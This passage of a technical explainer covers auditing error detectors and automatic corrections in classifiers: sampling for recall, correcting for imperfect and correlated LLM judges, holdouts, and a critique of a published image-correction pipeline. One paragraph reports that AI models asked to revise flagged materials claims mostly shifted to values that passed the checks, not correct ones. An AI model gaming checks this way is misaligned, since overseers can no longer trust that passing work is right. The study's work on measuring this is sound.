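A threshold that worked on calibration examples may not work on live data, and developers usually have to label some live data to find out. They can estimate precision by labelling a random sample of flagged predictions. To estimate recall, they also need to label a random sample of unflagged predictions, because those include the errors the detector missed.

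### Labelling flagged and unflagged predictions

In the running example with 1,000 errors, the detector flags 780 predictions, of which 600 are wrong. It passes the other 9,220, of which 400 are wrong. If developers label 200 of the flagged predictions, their estimate of precision will usually be within about 6 points of the true 77%.

Recall is much harder to measure. A random sample of 200 unflagged predictions contains about nine errors on average, and 95% of such samples contain between 3 and 14. Developers who found three errors would estimate that the detector missed 3/200 × 9,220 = 138, for a recall of 600/738, or 81%. If they found 14, they would estimate 645 missed errors and a recall of 48%. They would need about 2,000 labels to get within 5 points of the true recall of 60%.

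The problem gets worse as the classifier improves. With only 100 errors in 10,000 predictions, the detector misses 40, which are spread among 9,742 unflagged predictions. A sample of 200 of these would contain no errors 44% of the time, giving an estimated recall of 100%. But finding no errors in 200 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or 146 missed errors, so recall could be as low as 29%.

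### Sampling by detector score

Developers can estimate the number of missed errors more precisely with the same number of labels by dividing the unflagged predictions into bands by error score and sampling each band separately. They multiply the share of errors found in each band's sample by the band's size and add up the results. The table shows how to divide 200 labels among three bands to minimize the sampling error, using the score distribution from the section on thresholds.

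| Error score | Predictions | Errors | Labels | Missed errors represented by each one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.45 | 510 | 150 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 1,410 | 150 | 57 | 25 |
| Below 0.05 | 7,300 | 100 | 112 | 65 |

The estimate of recall would now usually fall between 50% and 76%, rather than 48% and 81%. A simple random sample would need about 300 labels to match this range. The gain is modest because 100 of the missed errors, a quarter of the total, have very low scores, and finding them still takes many labels. Skipping the lowest band would save 112 labels but leave out these 100 errors, so recall would appear to be 67%.

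The gain can be larger with a better score. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests a model that finds paragraphs about wages, which are rare in the text it searches. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this kind of sampling for measuring how many rule-breaking comments a platform misses. It points out that a poor score makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people still decide whether each sampled comment breaks the rules.

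This holds only if every prediction has a known chance of selection. Pinelo and colleagues' satellite service instead sends experts the scenes that its classifier gives the highest scores for waves. In one five-week period, 18.6% of the reviewed scenes contained waves, compared with an estimated 5% of all scenes. Flags with high scores are more often correct, so the measured precision is probably too high. Reweighting the scenes afterwards can't correct this, because some had no chance of review. Pinelo and colleagues recommend adding randomly selected scenes to the review queue.

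### Correcting for an imperfect referee

So far, we have assumed that the labels are perfect. In practice, the referee that decides whether a sampled prediction is correct may be a reviewer, another model or an automatic check, and all of them make mistakes. A referee's sensitivity, Se, is the share of wrong predictions that it labels wrong, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of correct predictions that it labels correct.

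Suppose a share π of the sampled predictions is really wrong. The referee calls a share Se of these wrong, plus a share 1 − Sp of the correct ones. The total share it calls wrong is therefore

a = π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives

π = (a + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when language models grade other models' answers.

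Ignoring sampling error, a referee with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would call 549 of the 780 flagged predictions wrong, so precision would appear to be 70% instead of 77%. It would also call 801 of the unflagged predictions wrong, of which 360 are real errors and 441 are correct predictions. Recall would then appear to be 549/1,350, or 41%, instead of 60%. Applying the correction to each group recovers both true values.

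The corrected recall depends heavily on specificity, because correct predictions far outnumber errors in the unflagged group. If developers assumed a specificity of 97% instead of 95%, they would calculate a recall of 50%. At 92% specificity they would calculate a recall of 88%, and at 91% the estimated number of missed errors would be negative. Developers can't reliably distinguish between these specificities with a hundred labelled correct predictions.

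Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether recommended items exist in a catalog. For one catalog, the specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correction reduced a difference between two groups from 11.3 points to 3.2. With 48 calibration labels per group, the corrected estimate was too uncertain to rule out a true difference of zero.

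The correction divides any sampling error in the measured share by the denominator, Se + Sp − 1. The denominator is 0.85 in the example, but it is only 0.2 for a referee with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, which makes the error five times larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the denominator with every corrected estimate.

The denominator can also change when the classifier does. On biology questions, Fiedler found that one judge's denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using a single calibration for both models led to a confident conclusion that the weaker model was more accurate. Developers should therefore measure the referee again on a new classifier's predictions.

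Human referees, like the radiologists described earlier, can be swayed by the machine's verdict. The labelling form in the recommender study displayed that verdict. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had a reviewer classify each security incident from its text alone, then look at three language models' votes and make a final decision. The reviewer's initial classification is safer to use for an audit, since the votes may have influenced the final decision.

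Their results also show why an audit should report precision separately for each predicted class. The models' precision ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst. An error detector with an overall precision of 77% could have precision well below break-even for some classes.

Sometimes the number that reaches an audit leaves out the judge's findings. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model acting as judge had noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate didn't use those notes. Statistical correction can't recover an error rate from the gate's results, because they are the same whether or not there are errors.

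### When the referee and the detector make the same mistakes

The correction assumes that the referee is equally reliable on flagged and unflagged predictions. This assumption fails if the referee tends to err on the same cases as the detector, which is likely when both are similar models.

Suppose the referee still has an overall sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, but its mistakes now overlap with the detector's. It misses 80 of the 400 errors that the detector missed and only 20 of the 600 that the detector caught. It also marks some correct predictions as errors, including 90 of the 180 that the detector flagged and 360 of the 8,820 that the detector passed.

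| | True value | Separate mistakes, uncorrected | Separate mistakes, corrected | Overlapping mistakes, uncorrected | Overlapping mistakes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 77% | 70% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| Recall | 60% | 41% | 60% | 50% | 74% |

When the mistakes overlap, the correction makes the detector look far better than it is. The corrected total is still exactly 1,000 errors, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem.

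Medical researchers know this effect well. In an example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% when judged against a second test whose mistakes are correlated with its own. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated correlated mistakes and found that all the standard correction methods performed poorly.

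Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges pass a wrong answer when they would have given the same one, which inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges together carried only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their mistakes had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected in the whole test.

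Using another type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built in a different way. It is better to have experts label a random subset of both the flagged and unflagged samples, then calculate the referee's sensitivity and specificity separately for each. This takes many labels because the unflagged sample contains few errors.

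### Logging and random holdouts

An automatic correction can hide its own damage by overwriting the evidence. Suppose developers audit 780 flagged predictions after correction and find that 300 of the final answers are right. At least two histories would produce this result:

- The detector had a precision of 77%, and the correction repaired half of the 600 errors and spoiled all 180 correct answers. The number of correct answers rose from 180 to 300.
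- The detector had a precision of 38%, and the correction repaired all 300 errors but spoiled 480 correct answers. The number of correct answers fell from 480 to 300.

Developers can distinguish these cases only if the system has logged the original predictions. The log should also contain the error score, the threshold, the action taken, the final answer and each prediction's chance of selection for an audit. Developers should collect the true class of an input rather than a judgment of whether one answer was right. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) notes that developers can use a full class label to judge every candidate model on the same input. They can also use it to check whether the original prediction and the correction were right, and what result any alternative threshold would have given.

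The detector can't check corrections made in response to its own flags. Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, used programmed physical checks to flag impossible claims that AI models made about materials, then asked the models to revise them. The share of claims passing the checks rose in all four models, from 37% to 64% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But only 30% of the final claims about X-ray diffraction and 10% of those about spectra were accurate. Some gap was expected because the accuracy test was stricter than the physical checks, but Kurban and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly moved to values that passed the checks rather than to the right ones.

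Logging isn't enough when acting on a flag changes what happens next. If a bank blocks a payment, no customer will later dispute it, so the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. If a critic interrupts an agent, nobody sees how the attempt would otherwise have ended. In these cases, developers need a random holdout, a randomly chosen share of flags on which the system takes no action.

In the running example, a 10% holdout would leave 78 flags uncorrected. With the replacement label that is right half the time, the system would lose about 12 of the 120 correct answers it would otherwise gain. About 23% of the held-out answers would be right, compared with 38% of the corrected ones. Even if developers labelled every flag, this 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 10 points. If they could instead check both the original and corrected answers for each of the 780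 flagged inputs, the margin would be about 5 points.

The holdout has to be random. If staff exempt the flags they doubt, the uncorrected group will contain more false flags than the corrected one, making the comparison unfair. When leaving a likely error in place would be dangerous, developers can send the holdout to human reviewers. This compares automatic correction with human review rather than with no correction.

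### What a 50-task pilot can show

A small pilot that runs tasks with and without the correction can reveal serious harm before release. Vasudev and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 tasks for a critic that interrupts AI agents. The results provide estimates of r, the share of failing tasks that the correction rescues, and d, the share of successful tasks that it disrupts. The break-even failure rate can then be estimated from r and d.

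Vasudev and colleagues tried this with Qwen-3-8B on 50 simulated household tasks. They estimated r at 12% and d at 56%, which put the break-even failure rate at 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time without the critic, so they predicted that the critic would help, and it did in the full test of 202 tasks.

The pilot's evidence was weak, though. The published percentages are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks, or 150 attempts, of which only 16 succeeded without the critic. The critic disrupted 9 of those successes and rescued 16 of the 134 failures, a net gain of 7 attempts, or 4.7 percentage points. If rescues and disruptions were equally likely, at least 16 of the 25 changes would be rescues about 11% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger because the three runs used the same tasks.

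The value of d is especially uncertain because it comes from just 16 successful attempts, and its 95% interval runs from about 33% to 77%. The pilot also overestimated the benefit of undoing the agent's last step, which raised success by 4.7 points in the pilot but only 1.1 to 2.1 points in the full test.

A 50-task pilot is much better at detecting a large drop, such as MiniMax-M2.1's 26-point fall on HotPotQA. In 50 tasks, that fall might appear as 16 disruptions and 3 rescues, a split that chance alone would produce less than once in 200 trials. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 5-point change takes about 100 tasks with three runs each, while 30 tasks with three runs each can reveal only changes of about 12 points or more. A developer can therefore use 50 tasks to rule out a large drop, but not to confirm a gain of two or three points.

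Results from a pilot on one type of task may not apply to another. Vasudev and colleagues did not test this, but they expect such transfer to be unreliable because their own results varied so much between models and tasks.

For an ordinary classifier, developers should choose flagged predictions for the pilot, because fifty random predictions from the running example would include only about four flagged ones. Fifty flagged predictions would include about 38 errors, enough to estimate the repair rate to within about 16 points. The other 12 or so would be correct predictions, which is too few to estimate the damage rate precisely.

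### When the data change

When the base error rate changes, precision and the share of predictions flagged both change, even if the detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. In the earlier example, precision falls from 77% to 23%, and the share flagged falls from 7.8% to 2.6%. Developers can see the share flagged without labels.

If recall is still 60% and the false-positive rate is still 2%, developers can estimate the new base error rate by treating the detector as a referee in Rogan and Gladen's formula:

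(0.0258 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02) = 1%

Precision can fall even when the share of flagged predictions stays steady. Suppose the base error rate falls to 1% while the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 7.3%. The detector still flags 7.8% of predictions, but its precision is now only 8%. Labelling a small sample of flagged predictions would reveal the drop.

Pinelo and colleagues recorded a change of this kind after improving their wave classifier. Its precision was 92.7% on a sealed test set but 81.0% on scenes reviewed in the ten or so days after they froze that set, at the same threshold and with the share of waves held at 5%. The false-positive rate tripled, from 0.34% to 1.0%. AUROC barely changed, falling from 0.993 to 0.987, so a higher threshold could have restored much of the precision, though recall would have dropped somewhat.

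Results were worse in the later five-week period, with precision of 79.4%, recall of 66.9% instead of the expected 82.7%, and an AUROC of 0.933. The reviewed scenes contained an unusually high share of waves, which should have raised precision. Pinelo and colleagues conclude that the classifier had become worse at separating waves from other scenes, which a new threshold can't fix. Part of the fall in AUROC may instead reflect which scenes the experts reviewed.

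Detectors trained on hidden features can also lose their guarantees on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues set their robot monitor's threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures. Depending on the limits requested, the method set no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments because the calibration data couldn't support those limits. In all the others, both limits held on new attempts at familiar tasks.

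On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the experiments where the method set a threshold, and the limit on missed failures held in 57% to 90%. A simpler method that always set a threshold met its false-alarm limit in at most 21%. These percentages are rough because each comes from only a handful of experiments. They suggest that refusing to set a threshold on weak evidence helps when conditions change, but doesn't make the guarantees dependable.

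A detector can fail on types of error that weren't in its training data. Kurban and colleagues trained one to find physical mistakes from the text of a model's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.85 on types of mistake it had seen in training. When they left one of the six types out of training and tested on it, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.58, close to chance. This detector didn't use hidden features, but any detector trained on past errors faces the same risk.

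### Estimating performance without labels

Several methods estimate performance from unlabelled data, which could reduce the labelling needed for monitoring. The simplest treats the detector's scores as probabilities of error. The average score among flagged predictions estimates precision, and the sum of their scores divided by the sum of all scores estimates recall. If the scores in the running example are calibrated, they add up to about 600 over the flagged predictions and 1,000 over all predictions, which gives the correct precision of 77% and recall of 60%.

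In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate confidence separately for each class, because overconfidence can be worse when some classes are rare. Their tool then uses the calibrated values to estimate accuracy, F1 and other measures. Another approach, importance weighting, gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new inputs.

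*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that label-free methods commonly assume that the mix of inputs may change but the relationship between inputs and true answers does not. Suppose a hospital changes its criteria for a diagnosis. The images and the detector's scores look the same as before, but the classifier now makes 2,000 errors instead of 1,000. A label-free method would still estimate a precision of 77% and a recall of 60%. Someone who deliberately makes errors look like correct predictions can also make both the detector and these estimates wrong.

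Even the better estimates may be too rough for error detection. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests a method that uses the class proportions in the training data as a reference. Most of its estimates of the error rate were within 10 percentage points of the truth, and it was less sensitive to changing conditions than average confidence was. But with that margin, an estimated error rate of 10% could mean a true rate anywhere from almost 0% to 20%. Precision would be very different at those two extremes, so label-free estimates are better for deciding when to buy more labels than for replacing labels.

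### Deciding what to change

Developers should choose a new threshold when the detector still ranks errors above correct predictions but the flags just above the threshold are no longer worth acting on. This can happen when the base error rate changes, scores rise overall, or mistakes become more or less harmful. Developers can set the new threshold using recent audit labels if they weight each label to account for its chance of selection.

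Teams should retrain the detector when the ranking itself has got worse, or when audits find a cluster of missed errors of a new kind. If the classifier has changed, its hidden features may no longer represent what they did, so the detector needs retraining even before an audit finds a problem. Retraining a small probe takes so little compute that Podolinsky and colleagues suggest repeating it whenever the robot's control model or set of tasks changes.

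Automatic correction should stop when it is clearly doing net harm and no tested threshold fixes this. Suppose the break-even precision is 67%, and an audit of 200 flags measures precision at 55%. The 95% interval is about 48% to 62%, so the correction is almost certainly spoiling more answers than it repairs. Developers should also stop it if the repair rate has fallen or the damage rate has risen so much that the detector can't reach break-even precision, even if the detector itself hasn't changed. When damage is hard to reverse, it makes sense to stop as soon as the interval includes break-even and to resume only when the whole interval, updated with new labels, is above it.

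Frequent audits will sometimes raise false alarms, because a 95% interval checked every week will miss the true value two or three times a year by chance. If a surprising result isn't urgent, developers should label a second sample before retraining the detector. If correction stops, the detector should keep running and logging its flags. Developers can then label a random sample of the flagged predictions, which the system now leaves unchanged, to find out when correction would help again.

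## A published correction pipeline examined step by step

In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (May 2026), Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates argue that a system without an oracle should favor precision over recall. They tested their correction system, which can switch a flagged label from a cat breed to a dog breed, on three image collections. Their published figures allow a partial check of the argument.

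### Three models in a row

A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, predicts a class, and an error detector reads its output probabilities. If the detector flags the prediction, a third model predicts whether the error is severe. Only if it does does the system change the label, to the most probable class on the other side of the boundary. The detector and the third model are both gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees, each of which reduces the errors left by those before it. Together they add less than 2% to the running time, and the ResNet-50 needs no retraining.

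An error is severe if it confuses classes from two different groups, such as cats and dogs or benign and malignant tissue. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates call severe errors "non-human" and the rest "human-like", because people may confuse two breeds of dog but seldom mistake a cat for a dog. The names fit medicine less well, because doctors can also miss a malignancy. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, by Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), 89 dermatologists working without AI recognized only 62.4% of melanomas.

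The other medical errors can also be harmful. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, note that experts often disagree about neighboring grades of prostate cancer, but a wrong grade can still misstate a patient's outlook. Below, "severe" means only that an error crosses the boundary, and "mild" means only that it doesn't.

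Earlier work also sorted errors by severity. In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) arranged classes in a tree and measured a mistake by how far up the tree the true and predicted classes first share a group. They also found that a classifier can lower its average severity per mistake by making extra mild mistakes. The pipeline doesn't benefit from this effect, since its total number of errors fell on all three datasets.

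### The published results

| | Pet breeds | Skin lesions | Prostate tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 18,500 | 1,512 | 2,122 |
| Correct before | 14,220 (76.9%) | 1,198 (79.2%) | 1,452 (68.4%) |
| Correct after | 14,363 (77.6%) | 1,262 (83.5%) | 1,468 (69.2%) |
| Gain in correct predictions | 143 | 64 | 16 |
| Severe errors | 1,843 → 1,702 (−7.7%) | 220 → 145 (−34.1%) | 191 → 167 (−12.6%) |
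| Mild errors | 2,437 → 2,435 | 94 → 105 | 479 → 487 |

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates give the detector's precision and F1 but not its recall, which follows from the other two because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With P for precision and R here for recall, not the repair rate,

R = F1 × P / (2P − F1)

For skin lesions this is 0.49 × 0.67 / (1.34 − 0.49), or 39%. The same calculation works for the paper's baseline, the maximum softmax probability.

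| | Pet breeds | Skin lesions | Prostate tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: precision | 62% | 67% | 49% |
| Detector: F1 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Detector: recall, derived | 28% | 39% | 10% |
| Softmax baseline: precision | 51% | 45% | 48% |
| Softmax baseline: F1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Softmax baseline: recall, derived | 76% | 72% | 54% |

On skin lesions, the derived figures imply about 121 true flags and 60 false ones, which gives an MCC of 0.42, matching the published value. They also reproduce the detector's other two published MCCs, 0.32 for pets and 0.09 for prostate tissue, to within rounding.

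### The case for precision

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates reason that the detector will inevitably flag some correct predictions, and that a detector built for high recall would cause too many false corrections. A conservative detector leaves most correct predictions unflagged, so the system can fix more errors than it introduces, even though it misses most errors.

The baseline's figures partly support them. On skin lesions, it raises about 225 true flags and 280 false ones. Moving every flagged label across the boundary would spoil all 280 correct predictions and repair at most 225 wrong ones. On prostate tissue, it would spoil about 395 and repair at most 365. On pets, the replacement label would have to be right for 96% of the true flags to break even. That is impossible because more than half of the classifier's errors there are mild, and moving a mild error across the boundary never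 repairs it.

But the pipeline changes a flagged label only if the third model agrees. On prostate tissue, the detector raised about 64 true flags and 67 false ones, so acting on all of them would have lowered accuracy. The system still gained 16 correct predictions, so the third model must have filtered out enough of the false flags. It might have done the same for the baseline's flags, but the paper doesn't report that test.

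The third model's task is easy on prostate tissue because there is only one benign class, so any wrong "benign" prediction is a severe error. A rule that labels every wrong "benign" prediction severe and every wrong cancer grade mild would sort 615 of the classifier's 670 errors correctly, or 91.8%. The third model's published accuracy is 91.9%, although it may have been measured on a different set of errors.

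### One threshold is not a comparison

The paper shows the baseline at a single threshold, where it flags far more predictions than the detector does. The baseline's lower precision is expected at that threshold, so it doesn't show that the detector ranks errors better.

In the published results for prostate tissue, the baseline caught more than five times as many errors as the detector, and its precision was only one point lower. With a cut-off strict enough to catch just 10% of errors, the baseline would probably be more precise than the detector.

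For the other datasets, we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the baseline's scores for right and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width. If the baseline's recall were lowered to match the detector's, its precision would be about 81% on pets, 64% on skin lesions and 67% on prostate tissue, compared with 62%, 67% and 49% for the detector. Real softmax scores don't follow bell curves, so this estimate can't replace a measurement, but it does show that the detector's apparent advantage in precision could come entirely from the choice of threshold.

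The detector's low recall may not have been deliberate either. Its training examples came from the classifier's own training data, where errors are usually scarce, and a detector trained on few errors tends to flag few.

The pipeline also doesn't show whether hidden layers help, because it compares two ways of using the model's output. The discussion describes learning to detect errors from the model's "latent representations", another name for hidden features, but in the method section the detector receives only output probabilities.

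### Repairs and damage

The paper reports the net gain in correct predictions but not how many the system repaired and how many it spoiled. The break-even rule needs both counts. The published error tables at least put limits on them, because a label that moves across the boundary can change in only four ways:

- A severe error becomes correct.
- A severe error becomes mild, when the new label is in the right group but is the wrong class.
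- A mild error becomes severe.
- A correct prediction becomes a severe error.

On skin lesions, the system must have repaired 64 more predictions than it spoiled. Shifts between mild and severe errors account for at least 17 of the detector's roughly 121 true flags, which leaves at most about 104 for repairs. So the system repaired between 64 and about 104 predictions and spoiled between none and about 40.

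| | Net gain | Least activity | Most activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 143 | 143 repaired, 0 spoiled | about 890 repaired, 750 spoiled |
| Skin lesions | 64 | 64 repaired, 0 spoiled | about 104 repaired, 40 spoiled |
| Prostate tissue | 16 | 16 repaired, 0 spoiled | about 56 repaired, 40 spoiled |

The right decision depends on where the true value falls in each range. If the system spoiled almost nothing, the detector was probably too cautious, and a lower threshold would have repaired more errors with little added harm. If it spoiled nearly as many predictions as it repaired, as it may have done on pets, flagging more would probably have done more harm than good, and favoring precision was right.

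### Which skin-lesion errors fell

For skin lesions, the paper also breaks the errors down by true class.

| True class | Prediction | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Benign | Another benign class | 64 | 78 |
| Malignant | Benign | 67 | 70 |
| Malignant | Another malignant class | 30 | 27 |

All 64 additional correct predictions were for benign lesions, and the number of mislabeled malignant lesions stayed at 97. False alarms fell by 78, while missed cancers rose by 3.

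Mild errors rose from 94 to 105 because the system confused benign classes with each other more often, while confusions between cancers fell by three. This contradicts part of the interpretation of Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, who see the rise as a sign that the system caught severe errors, such as cancers labeled benign, and turned them into confusions between cancers.

The results for pets show a similar imbalance. The number of cats labeled as dogs fell from 848 to 705, but the number of dogs labeled as cats went from 995 to 997. The imbalance hardly matters for pets, since neither mistake is worse than the other. It would matter more in medicine, where a missed cancer can go untreated, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

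The skin result is therefore an improvement only if a missed cancer is less than 26 times as harmful as a false alarm, because the pipeline avoided 26 false alarms for every additional miss. A doctor's threshold for taking a biopsy expresses how harmful the doctor considers a miss relative to a false alarm, much as the referral threshold did for suspected cancer. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a threshold of 20% for a prostate biopsy means that a missed cancer counts as four times as harmful as a needless biopsy.

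Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, consider thresholds from 2% to 20% relevant for suspected melanoma. The pipeline's result looks very different across that range:

| Biopsy threshold | False alarms as harmful as one miss | Net effect, in false alarms avoided |
|---|---|---|
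| 20% | 4 | +66 |
| 5% | 19 | +21 |
| 2% | 49 | −69 |

These thresholds are for melanoma, but the malignant group in this dataset also includes basal cell carcinoma and a precancerous condition, which are usually less dangerous to miss. The paper doesn't give the diagnoses of the 70 missed lesions.

A rise of three missed cancers is also too small to measure well how many false alarms the pipeline avoids per extra miss. Even if only three lesions moved, all in the same direction, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average between about 0.6 and 9. The true rate could therefore be as low as 9 or well over 100. The figures are good evidence that the pipeline reduced false alarms, but they provide no evidence that it reduced missed cancers.

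The size of the test set suggests an explanation. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates describe it as a random 15% of the data, but 15% of the 10,015 images in the main collection would be about 1,502. The official test set of the same competition has 1,512 images, and Barata and colleagues count 307 malignant lesions in it. If the pipeline used this set, the ResNet-50 classified 393 lesions as malignant, 86 more than there were, and the pipeline reduced that number to 312. The pipeline would then have improved accuracy mainly by correcting a tendency to overdiagnose cancer, but some doctors would want to keep that tendency.

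If the split was random after all, the same lesion could appear in both training and test images. Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, found 765 of 7,468 lesions in more than one part of an existing split of this collection. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports 886 images affected by the same overlap between the training and test sets of a benchmark built from the collection. Such overlap would inflate the classifier's test scores, and also the detector's, because the detector learned from the classifier's behavior on those training images.

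*Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026), which appeared a month before the pipeline paper, took the opposite approach to the same skin-lesion task. Its method multiplies the training loss by 20 when a cancer is labeled benign, which the paper calls a "fatal" error, and by 5 for a false alarm, which it calls "fail-safe". Compared with a ResNet-50 trained with a common alternative loss, missed cancers fell from 121 to 56 and false alarms rose from 176 to 252. That method accepted about 1.2 extra false alarms for each additional cancer it found, while the pipeline gave up some safety against missed cancers to avoid false alarms. The pipeline did not reduce fatal errors, which *Risk-Calibrated Learning* calls unacceptable in clinical use.

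### The prostate result

On prostate tissue, both kinds of severe error fell. Cancerous patches labeled benign dropped from 136 to 115, and benign patches labeled cancerous dropped from 55 to 52, so the result is an improvement on these two errors however they are weighted. Only confusion between cancer grades increased, by eight patches. The correction would be a net loss only if those eight errors outweighed the 21 fewer missed cancers and three fewer false alarms.

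This happened even with the weakest of the three detectors, which caught one error in ten, and about half of its flags were wrong. A poor detector can still be useful if a later step filters its flags well and most of the resulting changes are improvements.

The gain is small, though, at 0.75 percentage points. At the most active end of the range, the system corrected 56 predictions and made 40 correct ones wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, chance would produce a result at least this good about 6% of the time. The patches also aren't independent. This collection's test partition has the same number of patches, 2,122, and Zafeiriou and colleagues report that they come from 31 slides and only 21 patients. A few slides could account for all 21 missed cancers that the pipeline removed.

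In *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, retraining a ResNet-50 cut the share of cancerous patches it missed from 9.1% to 6.2%, a 31% reduction, compared with 15% for the pipeline. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 69.3%. However, the starting classifiers differed, and the pipeline has the advantage of working on networks that can't be retrained.

### Choosing a label without a detector

The paper lacks one important comparison. If developers can state how bad each mistake is, they can choose a label directly from the output probabilities, with no detector at all. For each possible label k, they add up the cost of every mistake it could be, weighted by its probability, and take the label with the lowest total:

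choose the k that minimizes Σ C(k, j) p(j)

Here p(j) is the probability of class j, and C(k, j) is the cost of answering k when the truth is j.

Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a 65% chance of being a mole, 10% of being a benign keratosis, 20% of being a melanoma and 5% of being a basal cell carcinoma. Suppose also that the penalty is 20 for a missed cancer, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for confusing two benign classes or two cancers. The expected penalty for "mole" is 0.10 × 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.1. For "melanoma" it is 0.75 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.8, the lowest of the four, so the rule selects "melanoma" even though the lesion is probably benign.

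Karthik and colleagues revived this classical rule for image networks, with costs taken from the class tree. They proved that with such symmetric costs the rule never changes a prediction whose probability is above 50%. Asymmetric costs remove that limit, as the example shows. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to answers that name only a group of classes. A system could then report "cancer" without guessing the grade, which the pipeline can't do.

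If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule based on them has a lower expected loss. A pipeline that uses the same probabilities can do better only where they are inaccurate and its trees have learned to correct them. Recalibrating the probabilities might give the same improvement with fewer components.

Evidence from skin lesions supports this simple approach. Barata and colleagues applied thresholds set by ten experts to an ordinary classifier's probabilities. The share of malignant lesions the system would remove rose from 78.2% to 88.9%, about 33 more of the 307, although a lower threshold also means removing more benign ones.

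A ResNet-50 trained only to separate benign from malignant lesions achieved about four-fifths of the pipeline's accuracy gain on that task, though it can't identify the type of lesion. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report that it was 89.4% accurate, compared with 85.5% for the original classifier and 90.4% for the pipeline.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates could test their preference for precision with the same images and models.

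1. Count the predictions repaired, spoiled and moved to another wrong label, separately for moves toward benign and toward malignant. Repeat this at several detector thresholds. If the flags added by a lower threshold still do more good than harm, the published threshold was too strict.
2. Send the softmax baseline's flags through the same third model and the same label change. Compare the two systems at equal recall and at equal numbers of changed labels.
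3. Retrain the detector on predictions for images that the classifier didn't see in training, first with the output probabilities and then with hidden features added. A large rise in recall at the same precision would show that the detector's caution came from its training data.
4. Have clinicians set the costs before anyone looks at the results, with a higher cost for melanoma than for less dangerous lesions. Then compare the pipeline with the lowest-cost label chosen from recalibrated probabilities.
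5. Try a stricter threshold for moves toward benign than for moves toward malignant. If missed cancers then fall while most of the reduction in false alarms remains, the single threshold was the problem, and the best balance between precision and recall differs by direction.
6. Keep all images of one lesion or patient on the same side of every split, and calculate margins of error by resampling whole patients instead of single images. On prostate tissue, this would show whether the gain extends beyond a few of the 21 patients.
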